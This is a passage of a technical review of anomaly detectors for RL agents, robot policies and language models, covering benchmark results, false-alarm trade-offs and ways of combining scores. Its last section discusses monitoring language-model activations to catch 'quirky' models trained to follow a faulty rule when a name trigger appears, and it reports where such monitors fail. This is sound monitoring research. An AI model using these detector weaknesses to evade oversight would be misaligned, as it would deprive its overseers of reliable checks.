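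A detector in use has no fault-free counterpart to compare with. If all episodes start similarly, it can instead compare each score with the normal average for that time step, as the follow-up's own detector, ACTI, does. Compared with using one average for all steps, this raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.009 at medium severity and made its alarms come about 16 steps earlier.

### Which faults the detectors catch

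The table shows the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC for each fault, next to the one that uses window statistics. Delays are averages in steps, and a miss counts as 334. A dash marks values that the published tables omit.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay | Window statistics, AUROC | Window statistics, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
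| Dropout | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Broken correlations | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 | – | – |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 | – | – |
| Scaled dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 | 0.899 | 27 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 | 0.799 | 81 |
| Delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 | 0.533 | 73 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 | 0.489 | 225 |

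The overall average for window statistics is 0.839, which implies an average of about 0.92 on the two faults with missing values. Window statistics therefore work well on seven of the nine faults and fail on delay and action-conditioned dynamics.

The result for broken correlations is less impressive than the fault's name suggests, because a detector can catch the fault without comparing sensors. Shuffling a sensor's readings in time makes them jump from one step to the next, and a detector can pick up those jumps from that sensor alone. A fault that kept each sensor's readings smooth but changed how two sensors relate would be a harder test.

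Window statistics are unlikely to detect a delay in an edited recording, because nearly all the delayed windows are ordinary windows that arrive late. PEDM does somewhat better because the recorded action no longer fits the movement that follows it.

Kernel density performs best on the stuck actuator fault, although it does not check whether the lander's actions match its commands. Mittag and colleagues attribute its performance to the unusual states the lander reaches after repeating the wrong action. The result therefore measures how far the fault pushes the lander off course.

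PEDM's AUROC of 0.636 on action-conditioned dynamics may be close to the best any one-step detector could achieve. All steps after onset count as anomalous, but the physics changes only when the main engine fires. If it fires in 27% of steps, a detector that detects every altered transition and performs at chance on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64. Mittag and colleagues don't report how often the engine fires, so this is only a possible explanation.

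Averaging scores over several steps could help, because the engine is likely to fire during some of them. In the follow-up, ACTI, which averages over 20 steps, scored about 0.90 on a similar fault in Breakout, compared with 0.60 for PEDM. But no detector exceeded 0.65 on the Acrobot version.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Kernel density has an AUROC of 0.919 for the stuck actuator, but at the threshold that catches 95% of the faulty steps, it also flags 51% of the normal ones. For gradual drift, PEDM flags 49% of normal steps at the same detection rate.

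The results also depend on how severe the fault is. Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM on five versions of scaled dynamics:

| Each change of state multiplied by | AUROC | Normal steps flagged when catching 95% of faulty ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.3 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.6 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 1.9 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 2.2 | 0.927 | 17% |

The last row matches PEDM's result in the main comparison, so that comparison evidently used a fault that more than doubled every movement. At 15%, PEDM is not much better than guessing.

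### Early alarms that may be false

Averaged over all nine faults, window statistics take 49 steps to raise an alarm and PEDM takes 272. PEDM is slow even where it separates faulty from normal steps well. On the five faults where another detector leads, the published averages imply that PEDM has an AUROC of about 0.95 but a delay of about 233 steps. The delay comes mainly from the strict threshold described earlier.

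Some of the window-statistics detector's fast alarms reflect real detection. It raises an alarm within one step of the onset of noise, dropout or broken correlations, and its quick alarms for scaled dynamics come with a high AUROC. Its 73-step alarm time for delay is weak evidence of detection, because with an AUROC of 0.533 it can barely tell faulty steps from normal ones.

A detector that ignored its input and flagged 1% of steps at random would have an average delay of about 96 steps over the 334 steps. At 1.3%, the average would be about 73, the same as for window statistics. An average delay therefore means little unless it is compared with the delay that the same detector and threshold would produce in fault-free runs.

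At the follow-up's thresholds, which flagged about 5% of normal steps, the order reversed. Window statistics took an average of 39 steps to detect a fault, compared with 12.5 for PEDM, although this comparison covered only four kinds of fault. These figures also include some false alarms that counted as detections by chance, since flagging 5% of steps at random gives an average delay of 19 steps.

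### What one lander and one policy can show

OOD-RL-Bench did not test DEXTER, and its window detector is much simpler. According to the follow-up, that detector uses the mean, spread and successive differences of each reading. The detector scores all of these together, while DEXTER scores each dimension separately.

In the follow-up's tests on six tasks, the simpler detector had a higher AUROC than DEXTER on five, by 0.006 to 0.041. DEXTER had the higher overall average (0.905 vs. 0.898) because it did much better on Acrobot (0.832 vs. 0.698). It also did better on Acrobot's scaled dynamics (0.766 vs. 0.621).

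The Acrobot results are therefore some evidence that a broad set of features can help, although the difference could also come from how the two detectors score their features. The broad set is slow to compute. DEXTER typically took 18 milliseconds to score a transition, over a thousand times as long as the simpler detector.

Results on the six tasks also show that a ranking of detectors based on LunarLander alone may not hold on other tasks. Kernel density beat Mahalanobis distance on LunarLander, 0.816 to 0.753, but on Humanoid, the simulated walking robot, Mahalanobis distance won, 0.959 to 0.666. A likely reason is that the state has 45 dimensions on Humanoid and only eight on LunarLander.

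For scaled dynamics on LunarLander, PEDM's AUROC falls from 0.927 in the benchmark to 0.790 in the follow-up, but milder faults could explain the whole drop. The follow-up averages over five levels of severity, and the five AUROCs in the severity table above average 0.791, though the levels are not identical. Training ten new policies may therefore have made little difference.

The two hardest faults, delay and action-conditioned dynamics, remain almost untested elsewhere. Before running any detector, the follow-up checked whether it could produce each fault at five distinct levels of severity. Both faults failed this check on four of the six tasks. For example, a nominally more severe delay sometimes changed the readings less. Only LunarLander and Breakout had a usable delay, and ACTI scored about 0.68 on both.

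### Putting different scores on one scale

Window statistics do best on most of the sensor faults and PEDM does best on most of the changes in physics, so combining them seems natural. Nasvytis and colleagues proposed a similar combination of DEXTER and PEDM but left it to future work.

Combining detectors may raise AUROC on LunarLander only slightly. Choosing the best of the eight detectors for each fault, which requires knowing the fault in advance, would give an average of 0.893, compared with 0.874 for PEDM alone. A combination could exceed 0.893 by pooling evidence from several detectors, but they provide little evidence on the two hardest faults. The gain in speed could be larger, because PEDM's average detection time is at least 115 steps for every fault. However, lowering PEDM's threshold would achieve part of that gain without a second detector.

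Combining detectors by adding their scores requires putting the scores on a common scale first. Suppose that PEDM's score in normal flight averages 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.001, while an isolation forest's averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If a fault raises them to 0.005 and 0.58, PEDM contributes almost nothing to the sum of the raw scores. Subtracting each detector's normal mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives 3 for PEDM and 2 for the isolation forest.

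This still treats three standard deviations as equally unusual for both detectors, which may be wrong. Squared prediction errors, for instance, often have a long tail of high values in normal runs. A conformal p-value avoids the problem by ranking the new score $z$ among $n$ recorded normal scores $z_i$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : z_i \ge z\}}{n+1}$$

If 29 of 999 normal scores are at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 30/1,000, or 0.03. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses such p-values to combine several detection scores while limiting the probability of a false alarm. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) sets the threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays below a target, such as 5%, with a chosen confidence, such as 90%. For an agent, the ranking should again use each episode's highest score, because single steps are not exchangeable.

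There are several ways to combine two p-values. One is to double the smaller of the two. Another is R. A. Fisher's method, which multiplies them to get $q$ and, if the detectors are independent in normal runs, gives a combined p-value of $q(1-\ln q)$:

| The two p-values | Double the smaller | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 0.002 and 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

With an alarm limit of 0.01, Fisher's method catches the fault that gives slightly unusual readings on both detectors, and doubling the smaller p-value catches the one that gives an unusual reading on only one. The second case is likely to be common when detectors are chosen because they respond to different faults. Doubling also remains valid when the detectors are not independent, whereas Fisher's method can then raise too many false alarms.

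### The cost in false alarms

The simplest combination raises an alarm whenever any detector does. If two detectors each raise a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes, independently, the combined rate is $1 - 0.99^2$, or 1.99%. With eight detectors it is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 7.7%. The combined rate is lower if the same odd episodes trigger several detectors, and it cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates, which is 2% for two detectors and 8% for eight.

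Keeping the total false-positive rate at 1% with eight detectors means allowing each one only about 0.125%, which makes every detector less sensitive. If scores follow a normal distribution and a fault raises only PEDM's score, by three standard deviations, PEDM catches the fault 75% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%. Sharing the 1% with one other detector reduces this to 66%, and sharing it with seven others reduces it to 49%.

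Stricter thresholds also need more data. By the ranking argument in the section on alarms, a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-out normal episodes, and a rate of 0.125% requires 799. A designer can avoid needing the extra episodes by calibrating the combination as a whole. The designer first uses separate normal runs to put the scores on one scale, then records the highest score that any detector reaches in each of 99 held-out episodes. The highest of those 99 values becomes the threshold. This method also accounts for false alarms that the detectors share, but a detector that occasionally has extreme scores in normal runs raises the threshold for all the others.

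Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more faults. If two independent detectors each raise a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes, both would do so in 0.01%. If each independently catches 80% of faults, requiring both catches 64%, while accepting either catches 96%. A fault that only one detector responds to would almost never trigger an alarm if both had to agree.

### Experiments with combined detectors

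The test closest to this proposal is in the ACTI paper, though it did not pair DEXTER with PEDM. It combined ACTI, at equal weight, with a detector that scores how unusual the current combination of state and action is. The added detector was meant to catch unfamiliar combinations that ACTI may miss because the transitions are still predictable. The average AUROC barely changed, from 0.958 to 0.957, and alarms came about five steps later.

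The average includes a gain on Acrobot, from 0.951 to 0.966, and a loss on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from 0.986 to 0.976. The added detector was much weaker by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.862, so equal weights may have given it too much influence. A second detector won't necessarily help just because it measures something different.

Robotics research compares alarm rules more directly, although its detectors look for task failures rather than distribution shift. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combined a predictor based on observations with one based on actions. Raising an alarm when either predictor was triggered caught every failure but very often gave false alarms. Requiring both to be triggered still caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms, so the paper recommends that rule.

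*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), by contrast, uses two detectors and counts an alarm from either one, because they cover different categories of failure. It notes that their false-positive rates may add up in the worst case.

*ReAP* (2026) combined a detector that recognises visible failures with a predictor that estimates the risk of the next actions, and compared accepting either alarm with requiring both. With the robot-control model OpenVLA, accepting either alarm caught 21 more failures but raised 15 more false alarms. With π0, another robot-control model, it caught 13 more failures and raised only two more false alarms. Whether accepting either alarm is worthwhile can therefore depend on the model being monitored, even with the same pair of methods.

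A more flexible approach learns how much weight to give each detector. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) did this for agents based on large language models, combining a recurrent network detector with one based on Mahalanobis distance. Of 1,002 episodes with deliberately injected failures, both detectors caught 372, exactly one caught 330 and neither caught 300. The learned combination had a higher average AUROC (0.826) than either detector alone (0.802 and 0.807). But on seven of the eight datasets, its AUROC was no higher than that of the better detector for that dataset, and its detection rate was no higher on any of the eight.

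The paper therefore recommends the combination as a default when nobody knows what conditions the agent will face, which is also when anomaly-agnostic detectors are meant to be used. However, learning the weights required examples of failures. A designer with only normal runs can put the scores on one scale and control false alarms, but has no data for deciding which detector to weight more heavily.

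## Features from inside the policy for agents that use images or language

In nearly all the tests so far, the agent observed at most a few dozen numbers, each with a fixed meaning such as the angle of a pole. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Computing DEXTER's 794 statistics for each number would give almost 9.8 million statistics per step.

These statistics would reveal little even with unlimited computing power. A pixel turns from light to dark whenever a robot arm crosses it, so its normal range is wide. A cup in the wrong place changes the pattern across many pixels but can leave each one within its range. The statistics suit text even less. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the mean of several tokens is meaningless because software stores each one as an arbitrary number.

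Designers therefore usually take features from the policy itself. Some detectors measure how unusual the policy's internal representation of an image is, and others measure how much its proposed actions differ from one another. Detectors for language models use activations, the numbers a model's layers compute while processing text.

### Distance in the policy's representation

A policy that uses images typically contains an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers called an embedding. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which monitors robot arms that learned by imitating human demonstrations. Its input combines the embeddings with readings of the robot's own position. The input has 274 numbers for a simulated arm that puts a square nut on a rod, and 6,732 for a real robot that wipes up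 a spill.

Xu and colleagues compared several scores, and the most consistent was one they call logpZO. It uses flow matching, a method that trains a network to turn data gradually into random noise:

1. Take an observation $O$ from a successful demonstration and a list $Z$ of random numbers of the same length.
2. Mix them as $O_s = O + s(Z - O)$, with $s$ between 0 and 1.
3. Train a network $f$ to predict $Z - O$ from the mixture and $s$.
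4. In a new run, compute $\hat Z = O + f(O, 0)$ and use its squared length, $\lVert \hat Z \rVert_2^2$, as the score.

With the single step above, which comes from the appendix, a perfectly trained network gives $\hat Z = 0$ for every normal observation. At $s = 0$, the mixture is just $O$ and contains no information about $Z$, so the best prediction of $Z - O$ is its average, $-O$. Xu and colleagues reason instead that normal observations turn into ordinary noise, which would have a squared length of about 274 for 274 numbers, and that anomalous ones turn into longer vectors. That would be true if the network moved from data to noise in many small steps, as the main text describes.

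The one-step score therefore measures how badly the network reproduces the observation with its sign reversed. It is closely related to an autoencoder's reconstruction error and has the same weakness. A network that learns to reverse the sign of any input will also do so for anomalies.

FIPER, the detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, uses random network distillation instead. One network has fixed random weights, so it turns each embedding into arbitrary but repeatable numbers. A second network is trained to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. Its error is the score, and it tends to be larger on embeddings unlike those in training. FIPER adds up the errors over a sliding window because policies can often handle a brief anomaly.

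Both detectors can detect only changes that alter the encoder's embedding. If the encoder has learned to ignore the background, a new tablecloth leaves the embedding unchanged, which is helpful when the policy can safely ignore the tablecloth too. But if the encoder gives an unfamiliar object the same embedding as a familiar one, neither the policy nor the detectors can tell them apart.

### Disagreement between proposed actions

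The policies in these tests generate actions by random sampling, so the same image can lead to different plans. FIPER's second score measures how scattered the plans are. Variance would be a poor measure, because it can be high when a competent policy has two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

Suppose the policy proposes eight positions for the gripper. In one case, four are 10 centimetres to the left and four are 10 centimetres to the right. In another, they are at −10, −7, −4, −1, 1, 4, 7 and 10 centimetres. The variance is 100 in the first case and 41.5 in the second, although the policy seems to have no clear plan in the second case.

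FIPER uses entropy, which measures how evenly the proposals are spread over different cells of space:

1. Sample a batch of plans, each of which covers several future steps.
2. For each future step, divide the space around the proposed gripper positions into cells. The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range in successful runs.
3. Find the share $p_c$ of proposals in each cell $c$ and compute $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$.
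4. Add up the results over all future steps in the plan, then over a sliding window of recent plans.

With cells 2 centimetres wide, the first policy has an entropy of 1 bit because its proposals are split equally between two cells. The second has an entropy of 3 bits because each proposal is in a different cell.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* introduces STAC, which compares successive plans. If a robot plans 16 steps ahead and makes a new plan after eight, the two plans overlap for eight steps, and a large difference over those steps suggests that the policy keeps changing its plan. Xu and colleagues ran STAC with 256 sampled plans per time step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. According to the FIPER paper, STAC's uncertainty also tends to be high when a policy is only choosing between two good options.

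### A shift without a failure, and a failure without a shift

FAIL-Detect and FIPER are meant to predict whether a robot will fail, which is different from detecting a shift. Xu and colleagues moved a simulated camera up by 10 centimetres partway through a task. Many runs still succeeded, while some runs with an unmoved camera failed. The table shows how well a perfect detector of the camera's movement would predict failures if the camera moved in half of all runs:

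| Task | Success, camera unmoved | Success, camera moved | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | 98% | 84% | 89% | 46% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 85% | 63% | 71% | 43% |
| Assemble a frame | 77% | 53% | 67% | 41% |

The detector makes no mistakes about the shift, yet it flags over 40% of successful runs and misses up to a third of failures. A good failure predictor should ignore a camera movement that the policy can handle, but ignoring it would count as a miss in the earlier tests of shift detection.

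Both detectors learn only from successful runs, so failures in unaltered conditions count as anomalies too. FIPER's two scores were higher on average in failed runs under unaltered conditions than in successful runs under altered ones. This is plausible because small errors can accumulate until the robot reaches a position that no successful run contained.

### How well robots' failures can be predicted

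FAIL-Detect's threshold changes during the task because scores vary even in successful runs. Xu and colleagues average the score at each time step over half of the successful calibration runs. For each run in the other half, they find the largest rise above that average. They then add the 95th percentile of these rises to the average to set the threshold. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, probably by mistake.) The method is meant to flag at most 5% of new successful runs in the same conditions.

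The simulated tests covered the three tasks above and the nut on the rod. The failures included a nut that slipped from the gripper or landed at an angle, and a dropped hammer. Xu and colleagues also tested towel folding and spill cleanup on a real two-armed robot. They pulled the towel away after the first fold, started with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one.

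They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculated it separately for altered and unaltered conditions, so a detector that only recognised the shift would also get 50%. But these averages use whichever score did best in each test, so they overstate what a designer could expect from a score chosen in advance. On average, logpZO raised its alarms before a typical successful run would have finished, while STAC usually raised them afterwards.

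FIPER's tests covered three simulated tasks and two on real robots. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each score alone and of both together. When the scores are used together, FIPER raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds. The last column shows when the alarm came, as a share of the maximum episode length, for only the failures that FIPER caught.

| Task | What changed | Embeddings | Action entropy | Both | Time of alarm |
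|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks into boxes | Block sizes, box positions | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Stack blocks | Block sizes, target position | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Push a T-shaped object into place | Shape and size of the T | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel (real) | Starting shape and twist of the rope | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Push a chair (real) | Starting position of the chair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
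| Average | | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The T-shaped object shows the difference between shift and failure. The embedding score triggered an alarm after only 2% of the maximum episode length, but its accuracy was close to chance. This is probably because the altered shape is visible in the first image, whether or not the policy can push the object into place.

The version of FIPER that caught 91% of failures also flagged 35% of successful runs, although its target was between 1% and 10%. Some of those runs took place in altered conditions, which the target does not cover. The published figures also use a separate threshold for each time step, and the FIPER paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not apply to these thresholds. With a threshold that has the guarantee, FIPER flagged 16% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures, and the average alarm came at 47% of the maximum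 run length instead of 30%.

The two real tasks had only ten successful runs each for calibration. If the margin is based on five of them, even setting it at the largest rise among those five gives an expected false-positive rate of one in six episodes. Five runs are too few for any finite threshold to guarantee a rate of 10%.

### How much these detectors use known failures

Neither detector trains on failures, but both use them indirectly. For some of the scores they compared, Xu and colleagues chose between observations alone and observations with actions as input "based on empirical performance". FIPER uses the window length and threshold type that gave the best results across all the test environments, and finding them requires failed runs. The FIPER paper tuned the competing detectors in the same way, so its comparison is reasonably fair, but new types of failure may be harder to predict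 than the figures suggest.

The real-robot tests of FAIL-Detect also used data from a known shift. With thresholds set under the usual conditions, most scores did worse under altered ones, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues got better results by recalibrating on successful runs from each altered setting. A designer can do this only after learning what will change, for instance that the towel will be green. The original thresholds may be better for detecting any change in conditions.

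### Learning from recorded failures

*SAFE* (2025) uses examples of failure to train a monitor for vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. A small network takes the activations from the model's last layer and learns to output high scores throughout failed runs and low scores throughout successful ones. The designer labels each run as a success or a failure but doesn't have to mark when a failure began.

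*SAFE* trained the detector on some tasks and tested it on others. Its comparisons do not directly show how much the failed runs helped, because the six competing detectors that also use the model's activations were given those runs too. For example, the distance-based detectors subtract the distance to failed runs from the distance to successful runs. Scores based on the spread or consistency of sampled actions did not train on failures. The next table compares the better of SAFE's two versions with the best of these action-based scores on unseen tasks. AUROC here measures how well a detector separates failed runs from successful runs, not how well it classifies single steps.

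| Robot model and simulated benchmark | SAFE | Best action-based score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Training on failures seems to help a lot in two cases and not at all in the other two. However, the best action-based score differed each time, and a designer without examples of failures could not have known which to choose. SAFE also adds less than a millisecond per decision, while sampling ten actions made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST about 2.2 times slower.

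The failures included missed grasps, imprecise insertions and objects that slipped from the gripper. Evaluating SAFE on held-out tasks shows whether it can recognise a missed grasp with a new object, but not whether it can recognise a type of failure absent from training. Ye and colleagues' experiment with pictures of clothes suggests that new types of failure should be tested too, because training on one kind of anomaly can make others harder to detect.

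Run length may also explain part of SAFE's success. One version adds up its outputs over the run, so its score rises with time. The FIPER paper found that cumulative scores work much better when failed runs last longer than successful ones, because these scores partly measure duration. SAFE's other version does not add up its outputs and had nearly the same average AUROC (0.77 compared with 0.78), but it processes the run in order, so it could also learn to track time.

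### Recognising altered physics from images

*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) tests shift detection rather than failure detection, using a simulated two-legged walker and a running cheetah, both controlled from camera images. The features come from a separate encoder, a JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which learns by predicting later embeddings from earlier observations and actions.

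The detector turns each window of a few consecutive images into an embedding, reduces it to 64 numbers and measures how unusual those numbers are compared with normal runs. For the walker, it uses the Mahalanobis distance from the average for normal runs. For the cheetah, it uses the density under a mixture of 16 Gaussians. The threshold flags 5% of normal windows.

Zhao made the torso three to eight times as heavy. On both agents, the AUROC was at least 0.99 and the detector flagged more than 95% of the altered windows at every weight. The detector and its threshold use only normal data, but Zhao does not explain why the two agents need different scores. If Zhao chose the scores based on results with heavy torsos, known anomalies influenced the choice.

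These changes were also severe. The walker's average return was 26 with a torso three times as heavy, compared with 935 when Zhao changed the friction instead. A walker that can no longer walk looks very different, so the detector may mainly be detecting that failure. This could also explain why none of eight methods reliably separated the weights used to define the known shifts from new ones, with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.67. Zhao attributes the poor separation to the encoder.

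For other changes in the walker's physics, Zhao reports results only for a simpler rule that assigns each window to the nearest of three average embeddings. One average comes from normal runs and two come from runs with heavy torsos, so this rule is not anomaly-agnostic.

| Change | Average return | Windows classified as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Torso twice as heavy | 40 | 30% |
| Motor gear ratio scaled to 0.3 | 63 | 46% |
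| Friction set to 0.2 | 935 | 99% |
| Damping doubled | 976 | More than 99% |

The rule does not flag the two changes that the walker can handle, which is useful for predicting failure but counts as two misses for a shift detector. The gear ratio result is worse for both purposes, because the walker can barely walk, yet the rule classifies nearly half the windows as normal. The density-based detector might do better, but its near-perfect results are only for heavier torsos. Zhao does not report detection delays.

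### Activations of language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual activity inside a model without assuming what triggers it. To test it, researchers need a model that sometimes gives answers for the wrong reasons. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained such models to answer correctly when a question contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob.

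In the original test, all the normal examples contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced each of the two names with a set of 16 and tested the detectors on names absent from the reference data. With one type of detector on one model, this made detection harder for most kinds of question.

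One of their detectors works as follows:

1. Give the model easy questions with Alice-like names and record the activations in one layer.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of these activations.
3. Give the model hard questions with new names from both groups.
4. Score each question by the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from the mean.

All the test questions are harder than the reference questions, so a detector cannot succeed by recognising difficulty. This resembles a test in which conditions have changed harmlessly in every case and only some cases are anomalous. But the model trained on both kinds of behaviour, so the faulty rule is new only to the detector. The models also answer single questions, whereas an agent acts over many steps.

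Johnston and colleagues tested many combinations of features and scores on two models. The table shows the AUROC averaged over their detectors. A dash marks cases where they report that the model did not learn to follow the faulty rule.

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
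| Modular addition | – | 0.89 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| The hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | – |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | – |
| Science | 0.52 | – |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic but often failed on other questions. Results also depended on the model. On questions about city populations, scores ranged from 0.91 with Mistral to chance with Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". The science questions were an unusually hard test because the correct answer was almost always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. That imbalance makes even normal test questions look unfamiliar, but no such imbalance explains the poor results on positive and negative texts.

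The Mahalanobis detector uses only trusted examples and had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The best detector that also had the unlabelled test questions during fitting reached 0.94 and 0.79. Those questions included the anomalies, so this detector would be less useful for catching an anomaly the first time it occurs. Another detector was trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, which anticipates the kind of anomaly in the test, but it averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

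A designer also has to choose which layer to monitor. On positive and negative texts, Llama's average result was 0.53 and its best was 0.74. Johnston and colleagues used the test labels to find the best result, and a designer with only normal data would not have those labels.

Using several scores on the same activations may add little. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector and another activation-based detector had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers, so the two tended to fail in the same cases. Features that estimate how much each part of the network influences the answer had a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis detector. These features sometimes worked modestly where activations did no better than chance, but simply joining the two sets did not improve the results.
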